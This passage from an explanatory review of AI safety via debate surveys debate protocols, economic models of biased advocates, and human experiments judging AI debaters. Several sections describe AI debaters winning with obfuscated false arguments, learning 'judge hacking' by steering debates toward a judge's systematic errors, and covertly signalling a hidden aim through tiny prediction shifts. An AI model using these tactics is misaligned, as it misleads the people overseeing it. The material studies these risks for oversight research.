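Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they show that Alice does not need a careless clerk. Suppose a bridge is unsafe and Alice wants to argue that it is safe. She picks a statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the steel came from the northern foundry", and makes two claims:

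1. The steel came from the northern foundry.
2. If the steel came from the northern foundry, the bridge is safe.

Together, these two claims imply that the bridge is safe. Exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing where the steel came from. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false.) Alice can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, which makes four, and again exactly one is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

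The mistake can be hard to find even if all the facts are available. Fast tests can prove that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. If Alice claims that the number has no factors below some point and none above it, Bob knows that at least one claim is false. To always know which, he would have to be able to factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because Bob might be able to explain why it is suspicious. But they report that they could build less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

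None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, since a Bob with unlimited computing power would find the mistake. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a supporting argument short enough to write out and check in full. They consider this a serious restriction, because experts are often justifiably 90 per cent confident of things they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

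### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this restriction and ask how little work the judge needs to do. In their basic protocol, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If the argument has T steps, the correct side needs computing power roughly proportional to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. This makes precise the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Bob can always find the mistake because Alice may not use an argument too long for him to check. The proof also assumes that he can predict how a person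 would judge any step.

People sometimes judge the same step differently, so another version of the protocol treats each human judgement as random. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She has to predict what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her prediction, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

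This version needs a further condition, because many small errors in such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The condition is that if every prediction is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The correct side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repetition can raise, and the number of judgements grows with the square of K. A constant number of judgements can still be large, and the protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K is 1. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and is not an estimate of how many a real debate would need.

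The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full. For example, a model that has written a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works. It may be able to recognize that the software works without being able to produce that documentation.

Older theorems showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But they require an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and they do not hold in general when the checker has to consult human judgement as a black box, seeing its answers but not how it reaches them. Competition between two debaters overcomes this limitation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover can still be enough in some cases, for example when the conclusion holds even if a small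 fraction of the judgements are wrong.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, lets Alice break up her argument as she goes along and no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob says how probable each one is. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. In each round the rules also compare Bob's new probabilities with his previous one, so he cannot simply contradict himself. Only the last round needs a human judgement.

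To see how this helps with the ledger, suppose Alice divides her claim directly into 1,024 claims, one for each entry. Bob knows that one entry is wrong but not which, so he gives each a probability of 1,023/1,024 of being right. Alice picks an entry and says that this is too low. She is usually right, and gains 1/1,024. Once in 1,024 times she has picked the bad entry, and loses 1,023/1,024. On average she gains

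(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0

Alice can't profit from a mistake that she cannot locate herself.

But Bob can give the same probabilities when the ledger is perfect. Alice then knows that every entry is right, but she still gains only 1/1,024 from any one of them. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend on such small doubts, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. The ledger has a ρ of 1,024. If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

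If Alice has a stable argument for the truth and can answer every smaller claim in it, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob can keep her average reward below that, whether or not her argument is stable. A lack of stability can therefore make the protocol reject a true answer, but it does not make it reward a false one. The stability requirement still excludes many arguments, including mathematical proofs, which fail if any one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to proof-checking software.

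The original 2025 main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each claim, as in the definition above.

Even the repaired guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in some ways. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob responds to it. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs it, because each step requires the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

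### How much the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They consider calculations made up of elementary steps called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with s gates, the judge needs to read at most

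log(s) + 3

bits, with logarithms to base 2. Bob's message takes log(s) bits, because it has to single out one gate among s, and the other three bits are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. This comes to 13 bits for 1,024 gates, 23 for about a million and 33 for about a billion.

The same method works if Alice writes out the calculation that the judge of another debate would have done. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to log(n), where n is the length of the question. They estimate that this is around 20 bits in practice for a question of a million bits, but that is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all its bits. If the original judge's calculation takes n³ gates, for example, the formula gives 63 bits. Both numbers are tiny, but a person reading one step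 of an argument usually needs some context to understand it.

This result does not help with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob always finds the wrong gate, and Alice may have to write an enormous transcript, although the judge reads almost none of it.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones, but she also has to say which of them are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that claim.

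Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption because 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the assumption, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't. If she claims that only 50 do, a single mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as 1 in 50. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and she loses.

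In both cases Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her claims are false. He uses the argument's structure to work out how often to pick each claim. If the argument is ρ-stable at each of d levels, he exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 293 separate debates would expose the false answer with a probability of 99 per cent. If each claim has 99 parts, a full check would cover 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for every question individually, and following the protocol is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

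Bob still does no better than guessing on the ledger. Alice's total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ = 2 at each of the ten levels, which gives 1/2¹⁰, the same 1 in 1,024 as before. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking one question at a time, so they call their protocol "instance-optimal". A better one would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, or perhaps the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

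### What the proofs assume

None of these proofs assumes that the debaters are sincere. The correct side only has to follow a particular strategy, such as giving true figures or pointing to a wrong half, and Bob can do this purely for the reward. His opponent may use any strategy that the rules allow, and the guarantees still hold, although in prover-estimator debate Bob may have to adapt his own strategy to Alice's. What the proofs require instead is this:

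- The judge answers the small question at the end correctly, or at least varies in a way that the debaters can predict. None of the proofs covers a judge who makes systematic errors.
- The judge or the software enforces the rules exactly, for example by rejecting two halves that do not add up. With cross-examination, the copies of a debater must also be unable to communicate.
- The correct side is good enough to find its winning moves. In the 2018 theorem and the work on debate query complexity, this may take unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the correct side must be able to produce or check the whole argument. In the two protocols based on stability, Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim she makes, while Bob needs enough computing power to estimate probabilities or to work out how sensitive her argument is.
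- Both debaters play to win. The proofs show that good strategies exist, not that training will find them.
- The question has a definite right answer and breaks down into pieces that the judge can assess. In prover-estimator debate and the protocol by Li and colleagues, there must also be a way of breaking it down that does not let a few small errors change the answer.

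## Models of self-interested debaters and fallible judges

Economists studied self-interested debaters long before anyone proposed AI debate. They modeled lobbyists, lawyers and companies who say whatever helps them, and asked whether a decision maker can still learn the truth. The answer depends largely on what the decision maker can check.

### Three documents

Suppose a company collects tolls on an old bridge, and the town council has to decide whether to close it. There are three documents: a record of a load test the bridge once passed, a certificate of the steel's quality, and an inspector's report that the main cable has corroded. Together they show that the bridge is unsafe. Nobody can forge the documents, but anyone can withhold them. The toll company hands over only the load test and the certificate, and the council leaves the bridge open.

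A shrewder council would ask about the inspector's report. If it knows that the company has one and would gladly have shown a good one, it can conclude that the report is bad. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party may be enough when the decision maker is this sophisticated and knows both what evidence matters and what the party wants.

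The council can conclude less if it doesn't know whether there is a report. Suppose half of all old bridges have corroded cables, and inspectors have visited half of the bridges, chosen at random. Out of 100 bridges, 25 have good reports, which their owners publish, and 25 have bad reports, which their owners hide. The other 50 have no report, and 25 of those have corroded cables. So of the 75 bridges whose owners publish nothing, 50 have corroded cables. The chance of corrosion for such a bridge is two thirds, which is higher than the original half but far from certain.

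Now suppose a ferry company that wants the bridge closed has copies of all three documents. It hands over the inspector's report and the toll company hands over the other two, so the council sees all three. The council doesn't need to know how many documents there are or what each company's silence means. Neither company is sincere in Habermas's sense, and the ferry company would have hidden the load test just as readily. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally bring out all the evidence for an unsophisticated decision maker, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition behind this result as a requirement that somebody must want the truth known, whatever it is, so two toll companies would not be enough.

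Debaters also need a reason to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider investigators whose pay depends on the decision. A single investigator who has found evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence for the other, because findings that cancel out lead to the same decision as finding nothing. Paying two advocates to win for opposite sides avoids this problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts without such payments. An expert may then search less because another is also searching, so a decision maker can be better off with one biased expert than with two. AI debate is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's model, because developers choose the debaters' rewards.

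### Claims that are hard to check

If both companies can forge documents, the toll company produces a favorable inspection report and the ferry company produces an unfavorable one, whatever condition the cable is in. The council always sees the same two reports, so it learns nothing from them. Opposed interests do not help the judge unless making a false claim has some downside for the debater.

The council might need very few checks to penalise lying in this way. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, argue that a debater does not benefit from lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test it and penalise the liar. The ferry company tells the council which report to ask the inspector about, and the council can check the claim with one phone call.

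Checking can also mislead a judge. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) describes debates in which two copies of a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters argued about invented countries. The judge, another copy, could not see the descriptions of the countries but could ask a separate model whether they supported a statement. Without any checks, the judge chose the false side in 1.9 per cent of 318 debates. This rose to 9.4 per cent with two checks and fell to zero with twenty, though only 39 debates tested twenty checks. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, chose the false side in 18.6 per cent of debates without checks and 26.1 per cent with two.

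About 60 per cent of the larger judge's new mistakes occurred because the checker wrongly rejected something the correct side had said. Better software might prevent these mistakes. The smaller judge's mistakes occurred mostly because it checked a statement by the wrong side, found that it was true, and trusted that side more, even though the statement was irrelevant to the question.

Questioning the debaters has a similar risk. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) model cross-examination in court and find that it may or may not improve decisions, because it can expose a lie but can also make the truth look false.

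### When facts outnumber turns

Kovařík and Carey's own model, feature debate, assumes that debaters know everything and do not lie. A world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater names an answer, and then they take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed N facts. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds, updates them on each fact, and ends with an estimate. A debater's reward is

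|judge's estimate − opponent's answer| − |judge's estimate − own answer|

so it wants its own answer to be closer to the estimate than its opponent's is.

Suppose each debater can reveal N facts. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, either debater can reveal them all alone, and the best strategy is to give the true answer. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows, depending on how the facts combine.

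Suppose the bridge hangs from six cables and is safe only if all six are sound. The judge thinks each cable is as likely to be sound as not, and each debater may reveal three facts. In fact, all six cables are sound. One debater reveals that three of them are, which raises the judge's estimate that the bridge is safe from 1/64 to 1/8. The other talks only about the paint, which doesn't change the estimate. Both debaters know the debate will go this way, so their best answer is "1 in 8", even though they know the bridge is safe.

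Kovařík and Carey's judge is partly to blame because it ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who reasoned like the shrewd council would notice that nobody had mentioned a broken cable and conclude that there wasn't one. Broader claims would help too. If a debater could say "all six cables are sound", its opponent would have to name a broken one, and the judge could check it. Feature debate does not allow such claims, though the proofs that halve a disagreement depend on them. Kovařík and Carey think adding them would be especially promising.

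But the judge cannot always learn from silence. Suppose six switches control a staircase light, and flipping any one of them turns the light on if it was off, and off if it was on. The judge has to decide whether the light is on. Knowing the positions of only five switches leaves the judge's estimate of the probability that it is on at 1/2, and no single switch favours either side. Both debaters do best by answering 1/2, which is always off by 1/2 because the correct answer is either 0 or 1. If the judge expects most switches to be down, learning that a switch is up reverses a confident verdict, and the debater who speaks last wins.

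A debater can also waste its opponent's turns. For example, it might reveal that the inspector had lost her licence, so that its opponent has to use a turn explaining that she got it back before the inspection. Both statements are true, but together they give the judge no reason to change its answer. The problem is worse when the opponent needs several turns to answer a single remark.

Kovařík and Carey suggest changing the order of the speakers to detect such failures. If the judge's estimate is 40 per cent when one debater speaks last and 70 per cent when the other does, at least one estimate is wrong by 15 points or more. But the estimate can be badly wrong even when the order makes no difference. In the debate about six cables, it is wrong by 7/8 in either order.

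Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as answers from people who have never met. Each fact then multiplies the odds by some amount, and its strength is the number of times it doubles the odds for the side it favours. Suppose five facts favour "safe", with strengths of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and two favour "unsafe", with strengths of 4 and 1. The judge starts at even odds. After two turns each, each debater has contributed a total strength of 5, so the odds are still even. All seven facts together give a net strength of 11 − 5 = 6, or odds of 64 to 1 that the bridge is safe.

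A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong points over a side with many moderate ones. But the judge can work out how large the error could be. Debaters present their strongest evidence first, so a judge who knows that three relevant facts remain knows that none is stronger than 2 and the total is off by at most 6. Kovařík and Carey prove a similar limit for questions where each fact matters at most half as much as the one before. Even if each turn reveals only part of a fact, the error is at most an eighth of the possible range after nine turns each, and at most a sixteenth after sixteen turns each.

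### Choosing a rule for the winner

Feature debate fixes how the judge reaches a verdict. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, instead let the judge announce any rule in advance and ask which rule makes the right side win most often. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples supporting her view and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more. The politician has time to check only four examples from each, and both can supply four.

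The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. A more systematic rule would rank all possible submissions by either economist in a random order, and the economist with the higher-ranked submission would win. If the economist who is right has 32 examples and the wrong one has 8, they can form 35,960 and 70 different sets of four, respectively, so the wrong economist would win only about once in 515 debates. If each submitted a single example instead, the wrong one would win one time in five.

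If the economists know each other's examples, the politician can use an even better rule. The politician marks a small proportion of the possible submissions at random. A marked submission beats an unmarked one, and a table of random results, published in advance, decides between two marked ones. With the proportion that Heckett and Conitzer choose, the economist with 32 examples has about 162 marked submissions on average, and the other usually has none. If the other has one or two, the first can almost certainly find a submission that beats them. The politician picks the right economist at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

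The complete table for this rule would have about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, which is too large to use as it stands. In general, calculating how often a given rule fails is easy, but deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. The rule also depends only on how many arguments each side has, whereas for the bridge, one report of corrosion should outweigh 32 good reports about the paint.

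### A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred

The judges in these models draw sensible conclusions from what they see, except that they forget that debaters select their evidence. Kovařík and Carey mention that a debater might also find a "bug" in a human judge, or use bribes and threats, which only have to be believable. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists more ordinary sources of systematic error, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests the effects of long arguments, technical jargon and other influences on people.

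Even rare errors can decide a debate if a debater can steer it towards them. In a version of the debate about a council's spending with 1,000 invoices, the clerk's sixes look like sevens, so the judge misreads ten of the invoices, taking £630 for £730. If the disagreement ended at a random invoice, the judge would get only 1 per cent of debates wrong. But Alice chooses where to put the false £100 in her total, and she puts it on one of those ten invoices. Bob plays perfectly, pointing to the half with the wrong total in every round, but this leads the judge to the invoice that the judge will misread in Alice's favour, so she can win every debate.

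She doesn't have to know about the sixes in advance. If she tries invoices at random in training, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding one of the ten within 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 300. Each success earns a reward, so she learns to repeat it. This is judge hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

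In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a way to tolerate such errors without knowing where they are. They assume that the judge answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, say 1 per cent. Bob may choose up to 1 per cent of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any particular 1 per cent of the judge's answers, so it can't depend on the judge's mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument this robust.

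If there are 1,000 invoices, Bob can change ten of them. Alice can no longer establish the exact total, because Bob can refute it by changing one invoice. But if 600 invoices were for more than £100, she can still establish that most of the 1,000 were. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, much like the proofs that require stable arguments.

A 1 per cent error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could ask strange questions, nearly all of which people would get wrong. Developers could measure errors on the questions that debaters actually ask, but they would then have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

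A reader of the proposal raised the opposite problem. Questions about one particular bridge make up far less than 1 per cent of all questions, so if Bob hears the topic before choosing which answers to change, he could change every answer about the bridge. Alice could then prove nothing about it.

Bob's set of questions would also be much too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest storing a copy of Bob, whom they call Cliff, and asking him about each question separately, resetting his memory each time. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions would show whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out most of his strategy before the debate begins, a problem Hilton and Irving have not yet solved.

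Nobody knows what ε should be either. Developers could estimate it by giving some of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful answers and then lower it slightly, though a value chosen for practicality may not be safe.

### Juries

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and argue that replacing the single judge with a diverse jury might reduce this risk. But if all jurors share the same bias, a majority vote preserves it no matter how many jurors there are.

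Suppose each juror is wrong about 1 per cent of questions, chosen at random separately for each juror. Among 1,000 questions, a majority of three jurors would be wrong about only 0.3 on average, so Alice will often find nothing to exploit. But a debate about a complicated subject could reach a million questions, and three jurors would then leave her about 300 to choose from. Five jurors would leave about ten, and seven would bring the average below one. But if all the jurors misread the clerk's sixes, Alice has the same ten invoices as before, even with a jury of a hundred.

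This is why Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to test a jury on the worst claims a debater can reach. A test with fixed, assigned claims, like the existing experiment with juries, measures how a jury does on average. Voudouris and colleagues leave open whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight confident jurors should get, and whether to combine people with AI systems.

### True statements that serve another aim

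Even when the judge never makes a mistake, debaters have some freedom to choose which true argument to make. Suppose the bridge is unsafe for three reasons: the cable has corroded, a lorry has cracked one of the beams, and a flood has shifted the foundations. Any one of these would win the debate. A debater that wants the council to blame its maintenance department will always cite the corrosion. It follows the rules and the judge reaches the correct verdict, and its opponent has no false statement to expose.

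Holland, Zhu and Xue study this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, where a debate about an unsafe bridge also hints at neglected maintenance. They give the debater two objectives. Its task objective Φ is to win, and its latent objective Ψ is whatever else it wants from the exchange. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the importance of the second aim, but considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above some acceptable level. If several strategies do so, it can choose the one that serves its other aim best.

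They then work out how much a debater could communicate in this way in doubly-efficient debate, using the version where Alice predicts people's judgements and the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can raise every prediction slightly if the council neglected maintenance and lower them slightly if it didn't. One step wouldn't reveal which she was doing, but the whole transcript would, just as enough tosses reveal that a coin is slightly biased.

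Larger shifts in Alice's predictions convey more information, but Bob is more likely to notice them and win. The constant K measures how much small errors affect the final answer. When K is 1, Alice can shift her predictions by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and keep her chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of what exact predictions would give. The guaranteed amount of information grows with Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a fixed share of what there is to know. At a shift of 1/2,400, this takes about 5.8 million steps, so the danger is greatest in very long debates.

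The theorem is about tiny inaccuracies that the rules tolerate, not about a choice between true statements. A simpler example in the same paper is closer to the case of the debater who always mentions corrosion. A program searches a list at random and returns the first fault it finds. If three quarters of the faults are in the second half of the list, the program returns one from that half three times in four. Every answer is correct, but it also gives some evidence of where most of the faults are. A program that could choose where to search could send such signals deliberately.

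Rewarding Alice for accurate predictions may not stop her, since she might value her other aim more than the reward. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob challenge her average error over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, so Bob can detect smaller shifts by using a longer window. With K = 1 again, a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a constant shift of 1/2,400. Alice then wins at most 1 debate in 150 if she makes such a shift, but still wins at least 3 in 5 if she predicts without a shift and is defending a true claim.

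The judge has to do more work to check a longer window, although the debaters' work at each step stays the same. Alice can also make her shift even smaller, but if she halves it, she needs four times as many steps to convey the same information. The remedy only covers constant shifts, so she might escape it by varying their direction so that they average to zero. It also would not stop the debater who always mentions the corrosion, because that debater's statements contain no errors to average.

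## Human judges who cannot see the source text

In 2022, researchers began testing debate on people, using questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly old science fiction. Its compilers had tried each question on people who had 45 seconds with the text and on people who had unlimited time. Experimenters can therefore pick questions that are hard to answer in a hurry but clear to anyone who reads the whole text.

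### Two null results

The earliest experiment consisted of a single exchange. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each defended an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three passages from the story to support it. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a correct answer and 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

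The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds per question. They could see the whole story but didn't have time to read it all. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' passages, and the story with both passages and arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, giving about 13,000 judgments for the 1,472 questions in the published data.

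With the story alone, judges were right between 62.5 and 70.2 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. The passages raised this to between 72.3 and 74.0 per cent. Adding the arguments lowered it to between 67.7 and 71.7 per cent. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. These 21 did about as well as the judges who had used the arguments.

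Perhaps the arguments failed because neither writer had replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers tried out 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 most accurate. These judges could again see the story, had up to five minutes for each judgment, and could abstain.

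After reading arguments and rebuttals, the judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. With only the story and the passages, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments to reward abstaining, wrong answers fell to between 13 and 14 per cent, with or without arguments. Reading the arguments made no statistically significant difference to any of these results. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and 90 per cent of the rebuttals for correct answers replied directly to the opposing argument.

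Both papers show only that the arguments did not help judges who could already search the story and see the passages the two writers had picked. This is a narrower result than the papers' titles suggest. The passages did help in the single-exchange experiment.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, removed the judge's access to the story. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The judges started with almost no information, and in 91 per cent of the debates their initial probabilities were between 45 and 55 per cent.

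Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and in 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, where they heard only one side. Debates were also shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent).

Consultancy looks worse when measured by the judges' scores, which penalise confident mistakes heavily and deduct 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who immediately calls the question a toss-up scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored higher in consultancies by calling every question a toss-up at the start.

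The evidence for a difference in accuracy is not very strong. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.04). The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, and one more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised p above the usual threshold of 0.05. An analysis that allowed for differences between judges gave p = 0.049. The debates also began in February 2023 and the consultancies only in June, so the participants had less practice at consultancy.

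Michael and colleagues also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60 per cent of the time.

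### What a genuine quotation proves

One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Soviet spy called Pashkov who sells ammunition to two Cubans. The question is whether he wants to use them as scapegoats or to cause trouble for the Americans. In one consultancy, the consultant defended the second answer, which is wrong, and repeatedly cited Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

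The software highlighted the line, so the judge knew it was in the story. But Pashkov says it to customers he is about to frame. During the sale he pockets one of their invoices and later leaves it in a stolen car for the authorities to find. The judge asked what someone defending the other answer would quote, and then asked for the story's opening and closing lines. After eleven turns the consultant still hadn't mentioned the invoice in the car, and the judge gave the wrong answer a 60 per cent probability.

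In a debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the passage about the planted invoice. After three rounds the judge was 99 per cent sure of the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked this example for its clear contrast, so it shows how debate can help but not how often it does.

Khan and colleagues used software to check quotations. It ignores punctuation and capitalization, looks for exactly the same words in the story, and labels the quotation as verified if it finds them. They told judges to trust only quotations with this label. A match proves only that the words occur somewhere in the story, so the speaker's claim may still be false, or the next page may change what the words mean. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that context, whereas the judge in a consultancy has to guess what to ask for.

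Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations matter by running debates with arguments only, with quotations only and with both. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was both debater and judge. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could make things up. It was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This fits the null results, in which arguments also did not improve on quotations. It also fits the economists' models in which interested parties can hide documents but not forge them, and opposed interests lead to the documents being disclosed.

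No equivalent test exists for the human judges in these experiments, who always saw arguments along with the quotations. But 13 of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### AI debaters with human judges

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for every debater and consultant. The model wrote 16 drafts for each turn, and a copy that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. Every session lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn for a debater and 300 for a consultant. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

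These judgments produced the accuracies given earlier, 88 per cent with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. In debates, judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript. The 60 per cent for people answering alone comes from 480 judgments on a different set of 24 questions, so comparisons with it are less exact.

Since many people judged the same question, 953 judgments are much weaker evidence than 953 separate debates would be. However, the team had already run seven smaller experiments with other questions, and debate did better in every experiment that included both formats. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86 and 92 per cent throughout.

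The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Judges were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their verdicts, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to as much as 98 per cent. This suggests that many mistakes were specific to individual judges.

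GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge was 76 per cent with debate, 54 per cent with consultancy and 48 per cent alone. It reached 92.5 per cent when it could read the story. Debate closed much of the gap, but people made better use of the same kind of transcript. The AI judges tended to favour longer arguments, were overconfident, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers were in the opposite order. The researchers limited the length of arguments and had the models judge every debate in both orders to reduce these effects.

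### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Both teams read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts | Debates, human debaters | Consultancies, human consultants | Debates, AI debaters | Consultancies, AI consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
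| Judge stopped after one round or just after changing sides | 33% | 12% | Fixed length | Fixed length |
| Correct side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
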